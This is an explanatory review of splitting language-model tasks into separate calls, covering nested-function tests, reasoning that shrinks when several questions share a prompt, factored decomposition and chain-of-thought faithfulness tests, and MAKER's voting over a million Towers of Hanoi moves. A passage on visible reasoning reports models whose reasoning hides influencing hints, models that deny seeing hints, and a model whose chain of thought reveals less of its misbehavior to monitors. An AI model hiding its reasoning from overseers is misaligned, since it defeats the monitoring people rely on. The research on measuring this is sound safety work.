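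Experiment 8 tested 11 existing open models on nested functions, where each function uses the result of the previous one. In one example, *lamp* adds 2 to a number, *door* adds 3 to the result of *lamp*, and *bell* adds 1 to the result of *door*, so *bell*(4) is 10. In the split version, the first model call computes *lamp*(4), which is 6. The next call receives this value in place of the definition of *lamp* and computes *door*(4). Answers were limited to eight tokens and Qwen3's reasoning mode was off, so no model could write out intermediate steps.

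For each model, the researchers also measured the largest number of levels that a single call solved at least 80% of the time:

| Models | Levels per call at 80% | Eight levels, one call | Eight levels, one level per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Mistral-Small (8 models) | 1 to 3 | 1% to 15% | 43% to 99% |
| OLMo-2 (3 models) | 1 | 0% to 3% | 4% to 6% |

The largest Qwen2.5 model could handle three levels. Phi-4, Mistral-Small and the middle-sized Qwen3 could handle two, and the other Qwen models only one. With one level per call, Mistral-Small still solved 70% of the problems with 24 levels.

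The split did little for OLMo-2, and on two-level problems it lowered accuracy from 43–72% to 37–59%. Every model got single functions right at least 88% of the time. If OLMo-2's first call was that reliable, its second call succeeded at most about two-thirds of the time. The second call had to look up a returned value as well as add to it, so the errors probably came from using the value passed between calls.

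Four models could handle two or three levels in one call, which reduced the number of calls from eight to three or four. However, their accuracy was only 24% to 51% this way, compared with 43% to 99% for one level per call. The product rule accounts for much of the difference, since four calls that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 41% of the time. A depth that a model can usually handle in one call may therefore still be too deep when several calls must all succeed.

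### Many tasks in one call

Reasoning models can write down intermediate results, but Li and colleagues found that they reason less about each question when a prompt contains several. In the same October 2026 experiments, the researchers measured how quickly this reasoning shrinks. They used groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions, with each group drawn from one of eight datasets. Each question had a label, which let them count the tokens of reasoning that open models spent on it. The result was approximately a power law:

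*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *k*<sup>*m*</sup>

Here *T*(*k*) is the reasoning spent on a question when the prompt contains *k* questions. The median exponent *m* was −0.54, which means a question gets about 55% of the reasoning it would get alone when it is in a group of three, and about 20% in a group of twenty. The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 across models and datasets. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models were not running out of context.

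Models cut their reasoning by about the same share on every question in a group, but accuracy fell mainly on questions that need long reasoning, which Li and colleagues call fragile. Accuracy did not fall on questions that need little reasoning, such as simple factual ones. Each model failed on much the same questions whatever the group size (a correlation of 0.81), but different models mostly failed on different questions (a correlation of only 0.24).

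This also means that a model often spends more reasoning than it needs on an easy question asked alone. To save tokens, Li and colleagues tested how well the model answered each question in groups of different sizes, then put the robust questions into large groups and the fragile ones into small groups or single calls. Compared with asking every question separately, this reduced output tokens by 43% on average across seven datasets without lowering accuracy. In the eighth dataset, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly every question had to be asked separately. Random groups of six saved more tokens, but they lowered accuracy on hard science questions by 10.5 percentage points on average.

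The 43% saving depends on testing each question many times beforehand. For new questions, a simple trained predictor estimates fragility from the text. It saved 31% on average and lost at most half a percentage point on any dataset. With Claude Opus 5, grouping by measured fragility saved 24% and lost 0.4 points, but the predictor saved almost nothing and lost 2.0 points.

### Whether reasoning models make splitting unnecessary

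A reasoning model can list subproblems and reuse its answers to them within a single call. A survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), describes chain of thought as implicit decomposition and least-to-most prompting as explicit decomposition. If the model already decomposes the task itself, splitting it into separate calls may only add handoffs.

Theory supports part of this objection. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, study a mathematical model in which each new token can draw on only a limited amount of information from the context. Earlier work had shown that, in this model, enough written reasoning can turn any problem a computer can solve into a series of easy steps. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that for some problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input.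 In their experiments, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to problem size, and its accuracy fell substantially when they limited its reasoning too tightly.

One call can work better than several for a single self-contained problem. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the newer model, gemma-4-12B, solved 86.5% of the competition mathematics problems in one call with chain of thought. With a chain of four calls, it solved 45.0%, or 82.0% when every call also received the original problem.

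Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that deeply nested work needs intermediate results. They do not answer the objection, because their models had no room to write out intermediate steps, and a chain of thought might supply those results as well as separate calls do. Li and colleagues' results answer it better because they come from reasoning models, including a frontier one. These models reason less when a prompt contains other work, so Li and colleagues suggest that agents hand demanding steps to subagents with a fresh context.

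However, their questions were independent, and the parts of a nested problem may behave differently. Training can also reduce the loss of accuracy. They compared three training stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Reasoning shrank by similar amounts at each stage, but the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy.

Longer reasoning is not always better. In an example from *D-CORE* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B used 1,616 reasoning tokens on a request that required several tool calls. When the researchers split it into three separate requests, the model used 799 tokens in total, and its combined answers were correct. This is only one example, and the researchers split the request by hand.

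The two 2026 studies leave the objection partly open because neither compared solving a nested problem in a single call to a reasoning model with splitting the same problem into steps, using an equal token budget for both.

### Finding the split automatically

Least-to-most prompting needs new examples for each kind of task. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* by showing the model how to split a range of other tasks. The model either proposes subproblems or labels the problem as small enough to solve directly. It repeats this for each subproblem, and further calls merge the answers.

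The model also labels the subproblems so one can refer to another's answer. In one example, it has to replace the names Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with their lengths plus one, reverse the list, and return the first two items. Subproblem P-1 produces 5, 6, 8. Subproblem P-2 is to reverse "{P-1}", so the software waits for P-1's answer before running it. P-2 produces 8, 6, 5, and the final answer is 8, 6.

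The researchers compared the method with chain of thought on Llama 3 70B, using self-consistency to give both similar amounts of computation. Splitting the problem and merging the results helped only on lists above a certain length. When the model had to join letters from a list of words and the prompts contained no examples of that task, the method began to outperform chain of thought somewhere between 10 and 20 words. When the model had to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list, this happened between five and seven words.

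Another approach uses the structure of the problem to decide where to split it. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a set of choices with constraints between them. Suppose Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free all day. Meeting Charlie in the afternoon would leave no time for Bob, so the two meetings have to be planned together.

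Their method, ACONIC, represents the task as a graph, with a point for each choice and a line between any two choices that share a constraint. An algorithm divides the graph into overlapping groups, with every constraint inside at least one group, and tries to keep the largest group small. The graph's treewidth is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest group. A low treewidth means the task divides into small parts with few links between them.

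On logic puzzles written as stories, the models filled in the answers over several rounds. Showing them only the conditions from the relevant group, instead of all of them, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 49.3% to 58.1% and Llama-3-70B's from 21.5% to 36.5%. But the benchmark supplied the constraints in formal notation, so the method did not have to find them in the story. The researchers point out that an ordinary constraint solver could solve these puzzles directly.

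Extracting the constraints from text would make the approach more widely useful. Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, use a cheap model to extract them and then predict whether another model will solve the problem. Given one problem a model will solve and one it will fail, their predictor ranks the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. This could help a developer decide when to split a task, although CIRCE does not split tasks itself.

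## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

In least-to-most prompting, each call receives the earlier subproblems and their answers. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested a stricter split, in which the calls that answered subquestions did not receive the original question. They mainly wanted to make the model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Readers learn little from checking the steps if the answer did not depend on them.

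### Factored cognition and its first tools

The approach goes back to factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organization Ought put it forward in 2018. Ought later applied the idea to questions about scientific papers in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). In this method, a developer starts with a simple split and runs it on cases with known answers, then looks through a record of every call to find the step that failed. The developer improves that step or splits it further.

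One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. Ought's existing system picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and asked a GPT-3 model about it. This gave the right answer for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 failures were trials that had used a placebo, but the system had not picked the paragraph that showed this most clearly. Accuracy rose to 98%, and nearly all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. However, a short script that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%. The paragraph-by-paragraph method had a clearer advantage in describing the placebo, where it scored 65% and the script scored 10%.

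Ought wanted people to be able to supervise how a model reached an answer, because training that rewards only the outcome might produce answers that merely look good. But Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to perform better unless tools for supervising the process improved.

### One question, three methods

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compares three ways for a model to reason before answering. One example question is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

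With chain of thought, the model reasoned freely in one call. It estimated that Scooby weighs about 150 pounds, compared the pouch to a small pillowcase, and answered no.

The second method also used one context, but the model wrote its reasoning as subquestions and answers. The subquestions were what kind of animal Scooby is (a Great Dane), how big a Great Dane is (32 to 36 inches at the shoulder) and how big a pouch is (about 12 inches deep). The model then answered no to the original question.

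The third method, factored decomposition, used the same three subquestions but sent each to a fresh context. The call that estimated the size of a pouch had no information about Scooby Doo. A final call received the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and again answered no.

When a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the first call leaves a placeholder for that answer, as in Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' method. The model fills in the placeholder before another fresh call answers the subquestion. Selection-Inference had similarly isolated its inference calls.

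### Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Two of the tests came from a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer from the part that remained. If the answer stays the same from the first sentence on, the later sentences probably didn't affect it.

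In the second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and had it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the reasoning.

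This dependence varied widely between tasks. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions, 96% of which the model answered correctly without any reasoning.

For the third test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added two kinds of biasing hint to prompts. In one, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked for the model's opinion. If a hint lowers accuracy but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. The researchers read samples of the reasoning and found essentially no mention of either hint.

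### Accuracy and faithfulness

The model was a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and it answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
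| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when every example's answer was A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Accuracy change when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

The second row is roughly the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning.

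Answering subquestions in fresh contexts made the final answer depend more on the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with chain of thought. Accuracy was still slightly higher than the 79.7% the same model scored with worked examples and no reasoning.

Writing the reasoning as subquestions alone tripled the effect of an inserted mistake, and fresh contexts added only about five points to that. Fresh contexts produced the improvement in the tests that cut the reasoning short or included the user's suggestion. With the suggestion, subquestions in one context did worse than chain of thought. The other hint had little effect on any of the three methods, and the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

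The loss of accuracy also depends on what the prompt contains. When the user suggests a wrong answer, subtracting the drops in the last row gives an accuracy of 64.7% for chain of thought and 72.6% for fresh contexts, even though fresh contexts were less accurate on neutral questions.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. In factored decomposition, the prompt for the final call described the subanswers as carefully selected and told the model to "defer to them on all matters". The chain-of-thought prompt only asked for the most likely answer given the reasoning. A model that follows instructions would change its answer more often with the factored decomposition prompt, even without fresh contexts.

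The answer was also far from fully dependent on the reasoning. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the inserted mistakes should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for factored decomposition, the model kept its original answer after at least half of those mistakes.

### Why isolation helps, and where it fails

A call that receives only "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" cannot adjust its estimate to fit an answer the user suggested, because it doesn't receive the suggestion. The final call therefore receives facts that the model produced without the suggestion in its context.

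But the call that writes the subquestions sees the whole question and can pass on a bias through them. One test question asked when people should watch out for vampires, and the correct answer was that they shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model began its subquestions with "According to common folklore and mythology", so most of the answers were about folklore. One fresh call replied that vampires do not exist, but others said that vampires are active at night and that the time to watch out is during a new moon. The final call chose "in dark places", which was not in any of the subanswers.

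The final call can also produce an answer that doesn't depend on the subanswers, because it includes the original question. Another question was about what to call the point at which a shoe changes form in the heat. The correct option was its melting range, and the researchers replaced the subanswer supporting this option with one rejecting it. With this change, the subanswers ruled out every option, and the reply to a further subquestion was "The melting range, or none of these". The final call still returned the melting range.

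Isolation can also make a model look less biased because information gets lost. In a separate test, users described their own views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. An unbiased model would have disagreed with them half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought and in 14.7% with factored decomposition. Its reasoning openly discussed the users' views, so the bias was not hidden. Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that factored decomposition probably did better because its subquestions left out who the user was, and they did not count the result as evidence of faithfulness.

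### Problems with the tests

These results describe one model from 2023, and later research has made the tests harder to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out that if a model can answer from the question alone, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about its reasoning. This applies to the Anthropic experiment, where the model got almost 80% of the questions right without reasoning. The comparison between methods is less affected, since all three were tested on the same questions.

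Stronger models also repair mistakes. *ReFIne* (2025) multiplied every number in the early sections of a model's reasoning by a random factor between two and five. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The larger models started with the wrong numbers, then reread the problem and corrected them, so they had used the altered text even when their answers stayed the same.

The effect of a mistake can also differ sharply between models that follow the same written steps. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) had models work through a fixed series of steps when retrieved documents might contradict what they had learned in training. Inserting a mistake into the steps had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash (64.1% sensitivity) but almost none on three Claude models. The Claude models still became more accurate with the steps, so steps can help even when the answer doesn't visibly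 depend on what the model writes in them.

Researchers still often use hints to test reasoning models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not by itself make reasoning unfaithful. In its experiment, researchers replaced all of the reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning was incomplete.

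### Visible reasoning in current models

Written reasoning still provides some information about how current models reach their answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective for detecting misbehavior than looking only at actions and outputs. But the reasoning often leaves things out, and a correct answer does not show that the reasoning was faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step depended on earlier text that it did not logically need. This hidden dependence correlated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right.

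Training can lower or raise faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lower it, because models are rewarded for their final answer even when their reasoning is incoherent. Ought had feared something similar. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to make their chain of thought as informative as possible about their output, which made their behavior easier to predict from their reasoning.

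The newest models can also do more without writing anything down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' did.

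A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out any reasoning could ignore the subanswers in the final call of factored decomposition and work out the answer from scratch.

### Separate calls with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 faithfulness tests on reasoning models with the same three methods. The closest study, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy and agreement instead of faithfulness. Nine models answered 1,433 factual questions from memory, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered directly, worked through a list of subquestions in one call, or received each subquestion in a separate call without the original question. The researchers checked every list by hand, so poorly divided questions could not cause the errors.

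The table shows results for four of the models, averaged equally over the six sets of questions:

| Model | Direct answer | Change with subquestions in one call | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

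Subquestions helped the older open model considerably, whether it answered them together or separately. Using separate calls instead of one lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about four points, much the same as in the 2023 experiment. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models have already learned to work through such steps themselves.

The separate calls were still useful for checking the direct answer. When their answer disagreed with the direct one, the direct answer was much more likely to be wrong. Having the model reply "I don't know" in those cases caught errors better than standard measures of uncertainty.

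## A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

In the experiments on subquestions, each call answered a different question. A system can also repeat each small step several times and vote on the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to have a small model solve a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They named the system MAKER and built it mainly at the AI laboratory of the technology company Cognizant.

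The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first one, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had asked reasoning models for the whole solution in one call. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary of the MAKER work, those models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. MAKER used 20 disks.

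### One move per call

Each MAKER call makes a single move. Its context contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the position of all 20 disks and a fixed strategy, which has two rules:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The call returns its move and the resulting position, and the software puts both into the next prompt. At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had moved disk 2, so the model moved disk 1 from the first peg to the second and wrote out the new position, using 256 tokens in all.

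Each MAKER call has to copy out the position's 20 numbers, whereas a whole-task call only has to list the moves. The copying adds chances for error, but it lets the context stay about the same length from the first call to the last. The position and the previous move contain everything the strategy needs, so no necessary information is lost between calls as long as the model copies the position correctly.

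Later calls cannot detect a wrong position, as in Pushkin and Abbé's design. Even a very accurate model would produce some wrong positions. At one error in 500 moves, it would make about 2,100 errors in a run of this length.

### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER therefore repeats each call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, three identical replies settle a move. If the first three split two to one, the leading answer needs at least two more votes. Replies count as identical only if they give exactly the same move and new position.

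To work out how reliable this is, suppose that a reply is right with probability *p* and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, such as right, wrong, right, right, right for *k* = 3. Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1−*p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as its swapped version. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, which gives

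P(move is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

All 1,048,575 moves have to be right, so the chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to that power. The table shows the result for *p* = 0.998, or one wrong reply in 500:

| Required lead | Moves that still go wrong | Chance of a perfect run | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
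| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% | 4.2 million |

Raising the required lead from two votes to three makes a run that would almost certainly fail almost certain to succeed, and takes about 50% more calls. At this error rate, each additional vote of lead lets the system handle a run about 500 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

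### Why long calls become expensive

The same analysis covers calls that make several moves. If each call makes *m* moves, a reply is right only if all of them are right, which has probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. Each of the likeliest wrong replies has one wrong move and *m* − 1 right ones, with probability (1−*p*)*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. The ratio between the two is still (1−*p*)/*p*, so each vote is as reliable as before. For a task of *s* moves, there are now *s*/*m* votes to win:

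P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1−*p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*/*m*</sup>

By this formula, longer calls make a perfect run slightly more likely, because there are fewer votes to lose. The drawback is their cost. The right reply and its closest rival together have probability *p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>, and all other replies scatter over so many different answers that they hardly ever match. The number of replies needed for one useful vote therefore grows as 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>, which is exponential in *m*. If *c* is the cost of generating one move, the whole run costs about

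*c* *s* *k* / (*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(2*p*−1))

The cost rises faster with the number of moves per call when the error rate is higher. At *p* = 0.998 and with the same lead, a hundred moves per call would cost 22% more than one move per call, a thousand about seven times as much, and ten thousand about 490 million times as much. At *p* = 0.9, ten moves per call would cost 2.6 times as much as one, and a hundred about 34,000 times as much.

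For a model this accurate, the cost of voting alone is a weak reason to prefer one move per call over ten. The formula also assumes that a model makes its hundredth move in a call as reliably as its first, but Meyerson and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the context fills up, which is their other reason for keeping calls short.

### Choosing the model and the lead

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated *p* for several models by testing them on randomly chosen moves. The strategy determines the correct answer at every point, so they could send thousands of positions to a model at once without playing through the puzzle.

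The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the researchers could use a test on part of the task to predict the error rate on the rest. Reasoning models had little advantage. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the expected cost of a full run was far lower with gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the researchers found its hosting service less dependable. They aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, which, according to the formula, required a lead of three votes with gpt-4.1-mini.

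In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini over 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 500, each run would contain about 20 errors, so the lack of overlap is good evidence that a second attempt usually avoids the first one's error. It is much weaker evidence against there being a few moves that the model nearly always gets wrong. If the puzzle contained two such moves, a random sample of 10,000 would miss both of them 98% of the time.

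### Discarding suspicious replies

The last part of MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before the vote. A move must consist of three whole numbers, and a position must contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. In the preliminary tests, the researchers had used software to repair badly formatted replies, but they came to think that a formatting error often means the reasoning has gone wrong too.

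For example, in one reply at step 539,011, disk 1 was lying on disk 2, but the model treated disk 2 as free to move. Three moves therefore appeared legal, although under the strategy there should be only one. The model went over the same moves repeatedly, raised the possibility that it had misread the stacks, and settled on an illegal move. The reply then reached its limit of 2,048 tokens before the new position was complete.

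About one in a thousand replies of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer replies. But longer replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate and did not change the required lead.

The filter did more to reduce shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves in the full run on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most two. There were many more when they allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds of reply brought the number down. The comparison uses pairs of votes from a single run, so it does not show how often complete runs would fail without the filter.

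### The move that took 18 votes

For each move, the software requested at least three replies in parallel. It generated the first at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, and the others at 0.1, which allows a little randomness. After the third round of votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds. A few moves needed more than five rounds, and step 10,241 needed 18.

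At that point, disk 1 had just moved. Disk 13 was alone on the second peg, and the third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt lists each peg from bottom to top, but the wrong replies treated 14, the first number in the third peg's list, as the top disk. They therefore moved disk 13 onto the third peg, which was illegal because the smaller disk 2 was on top.

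Some of these replies had the 13 at the start of the list and others had it at the end. Since the positions had to match exactly, votes for the same illegal move were split between two answers. The right answer eventually led by three, and it pulled further ahead when the researchers requested more replies. The wrong replies had passed MAKER's format check because their positions still contained every disk once. A few lines of code that tested whether each move was legal would have rejected them without a vote.

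### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea behind MAKER is much older than language models. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail. He proposed running several copies of each component and taking a majority after every stage, removing errors before they can accumulate. MAKER's problem is easier because ordinary code counts its votes, whereas in von Neumann's designs the component that took the majority could also fail.

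*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies von Neumann's question to problem solvers of any kind, including people and models. If voters' errors are independent, enough votes make the majority as reliable as anyone wants when each voter is right more than half the time, but more votes make it less reliable when each is right less than half the time. MAKER's requirement is slightly looser when wrong answers differ from one another, since the right answer then only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

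*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, describes MAKER as an independent discovery of the design that the study's theory recommends, which is to split a deep task and cross-check each part. It calls the resemblance structural, because the theory concerns checks that settle a claim with certainty, while MAKER relies on repeated sampling.

### When the votes share errors

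These calculations all assume that errors are independent, which matters a great deal in a very long task. Suppose voting works as in the table for a lead of three, except that each move has a two-in-a-million chance of being one the model usually gets wrong. The run would contain about two such moves on average, and the chance of a perfect run would fall from 99% to about 12%. A larger lead would not help, because extra votes on those moves make the wrong answer more likely to win.

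Even a weak correlation has a large effect when errors are rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two voters are wrong together. If both have error rate *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, it gives

P(both wrong) = *e*² + ρ*e*(1−*e*)

At an error rate of one in 500, two votes are both wrong on 4 moves in a million if their errors are independent, and on 24 if the correlation between them is just 0.01.

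Correlation also limits what a larger number of votes can add. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses this formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. At 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

In two studies, repeated calls to the same model were far more correlated than that. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty attempts were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, and using five runs instead of one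 did not measurably reduce the error for the worst-represented group.

The largest of these datasets comes from Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes gained almost nothing.

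Li and Hai also calculate how much error would remain with an unlimited number of voters. In the simplest version of their model, each vote depends partly on a factor that all voters share and partly on chance, and ρ measures the weight of the shared factor. If a single voter is right with probability *p*, the error of the majority cannot fall below

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, voters who are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time as a group. For a voter as accurate as the one in the MAKER table, the same correlation would leave about one wrong move in 10,000, or roughly a hundred in the whole run. A correlation of about 0.39 would leave two in a million, the rate that cuts the chance of a perfect run to 12%.

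### Whether different models help

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models could make the votes less likely to share errors. The evidence for this is mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned each voter a different reasoning strategy, but this did not improve the results.

Different models share fewer errors than repeated calls to one model, but they still share many. Li and Hai measured a correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different developers. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three unrelated models determine the outcomes of 1,189 real events from the same search results. Their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, and voting reached 83.43% accuracy, only one percentage point above the best single model. When the models discussed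 their answers before voting, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently.

Voting can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

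Lower correlation between two models' errors does not necessarily mean fewer joint mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two.

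These studies measure correlation in different ways, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Their tasks also differ from a move in the Towers of Hanoi. A model that has learned a law incorrectly will probably give the same wrong answer every time. In the Towers of Hanoi, gpt-4.1-mini could make almost every move correctly, and its errors typically did not recur on a second attempt.

Small steps with exact answers may therefore make errors more independent as well as less frequent, but the repeated wrong moves in Checkers Jumping show that this is not guaranteed. Anyone building such a system has to measure whether errors repeat on their particular task, using enough steps to find the rare ones where they do.

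### A guarantee that depends on independence

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies small steps and voting to office work, such as checking invoices, routing support requests and finding clauses in contracts. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. A planning step divides the job into small actions, and several cheap models perform each one. Software groups replies with similar meanings, and a model picks the best reply from the largest group. The system starts with five votes and can add more, up to 13 in total, if they disagree.

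In one example, the system compared an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract in eight actions. All five votes agreed on each of the first six. On the seventh, one model added a column incorrectly, and four more votes brought the majority to eight to one. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

Patel and colleagues report that voting reduces an error rate of 5% per action to 3.4 per million. Their appendix says this figure follows from the binomial formula for the probability that most of 13 independent voters are wrong, so it is a prediction that assumes independence. Confirming it by counting errors would require checking millions of actions. The reported figure also doesn't match the formula, which gives about 1.0 per million for these inputs.

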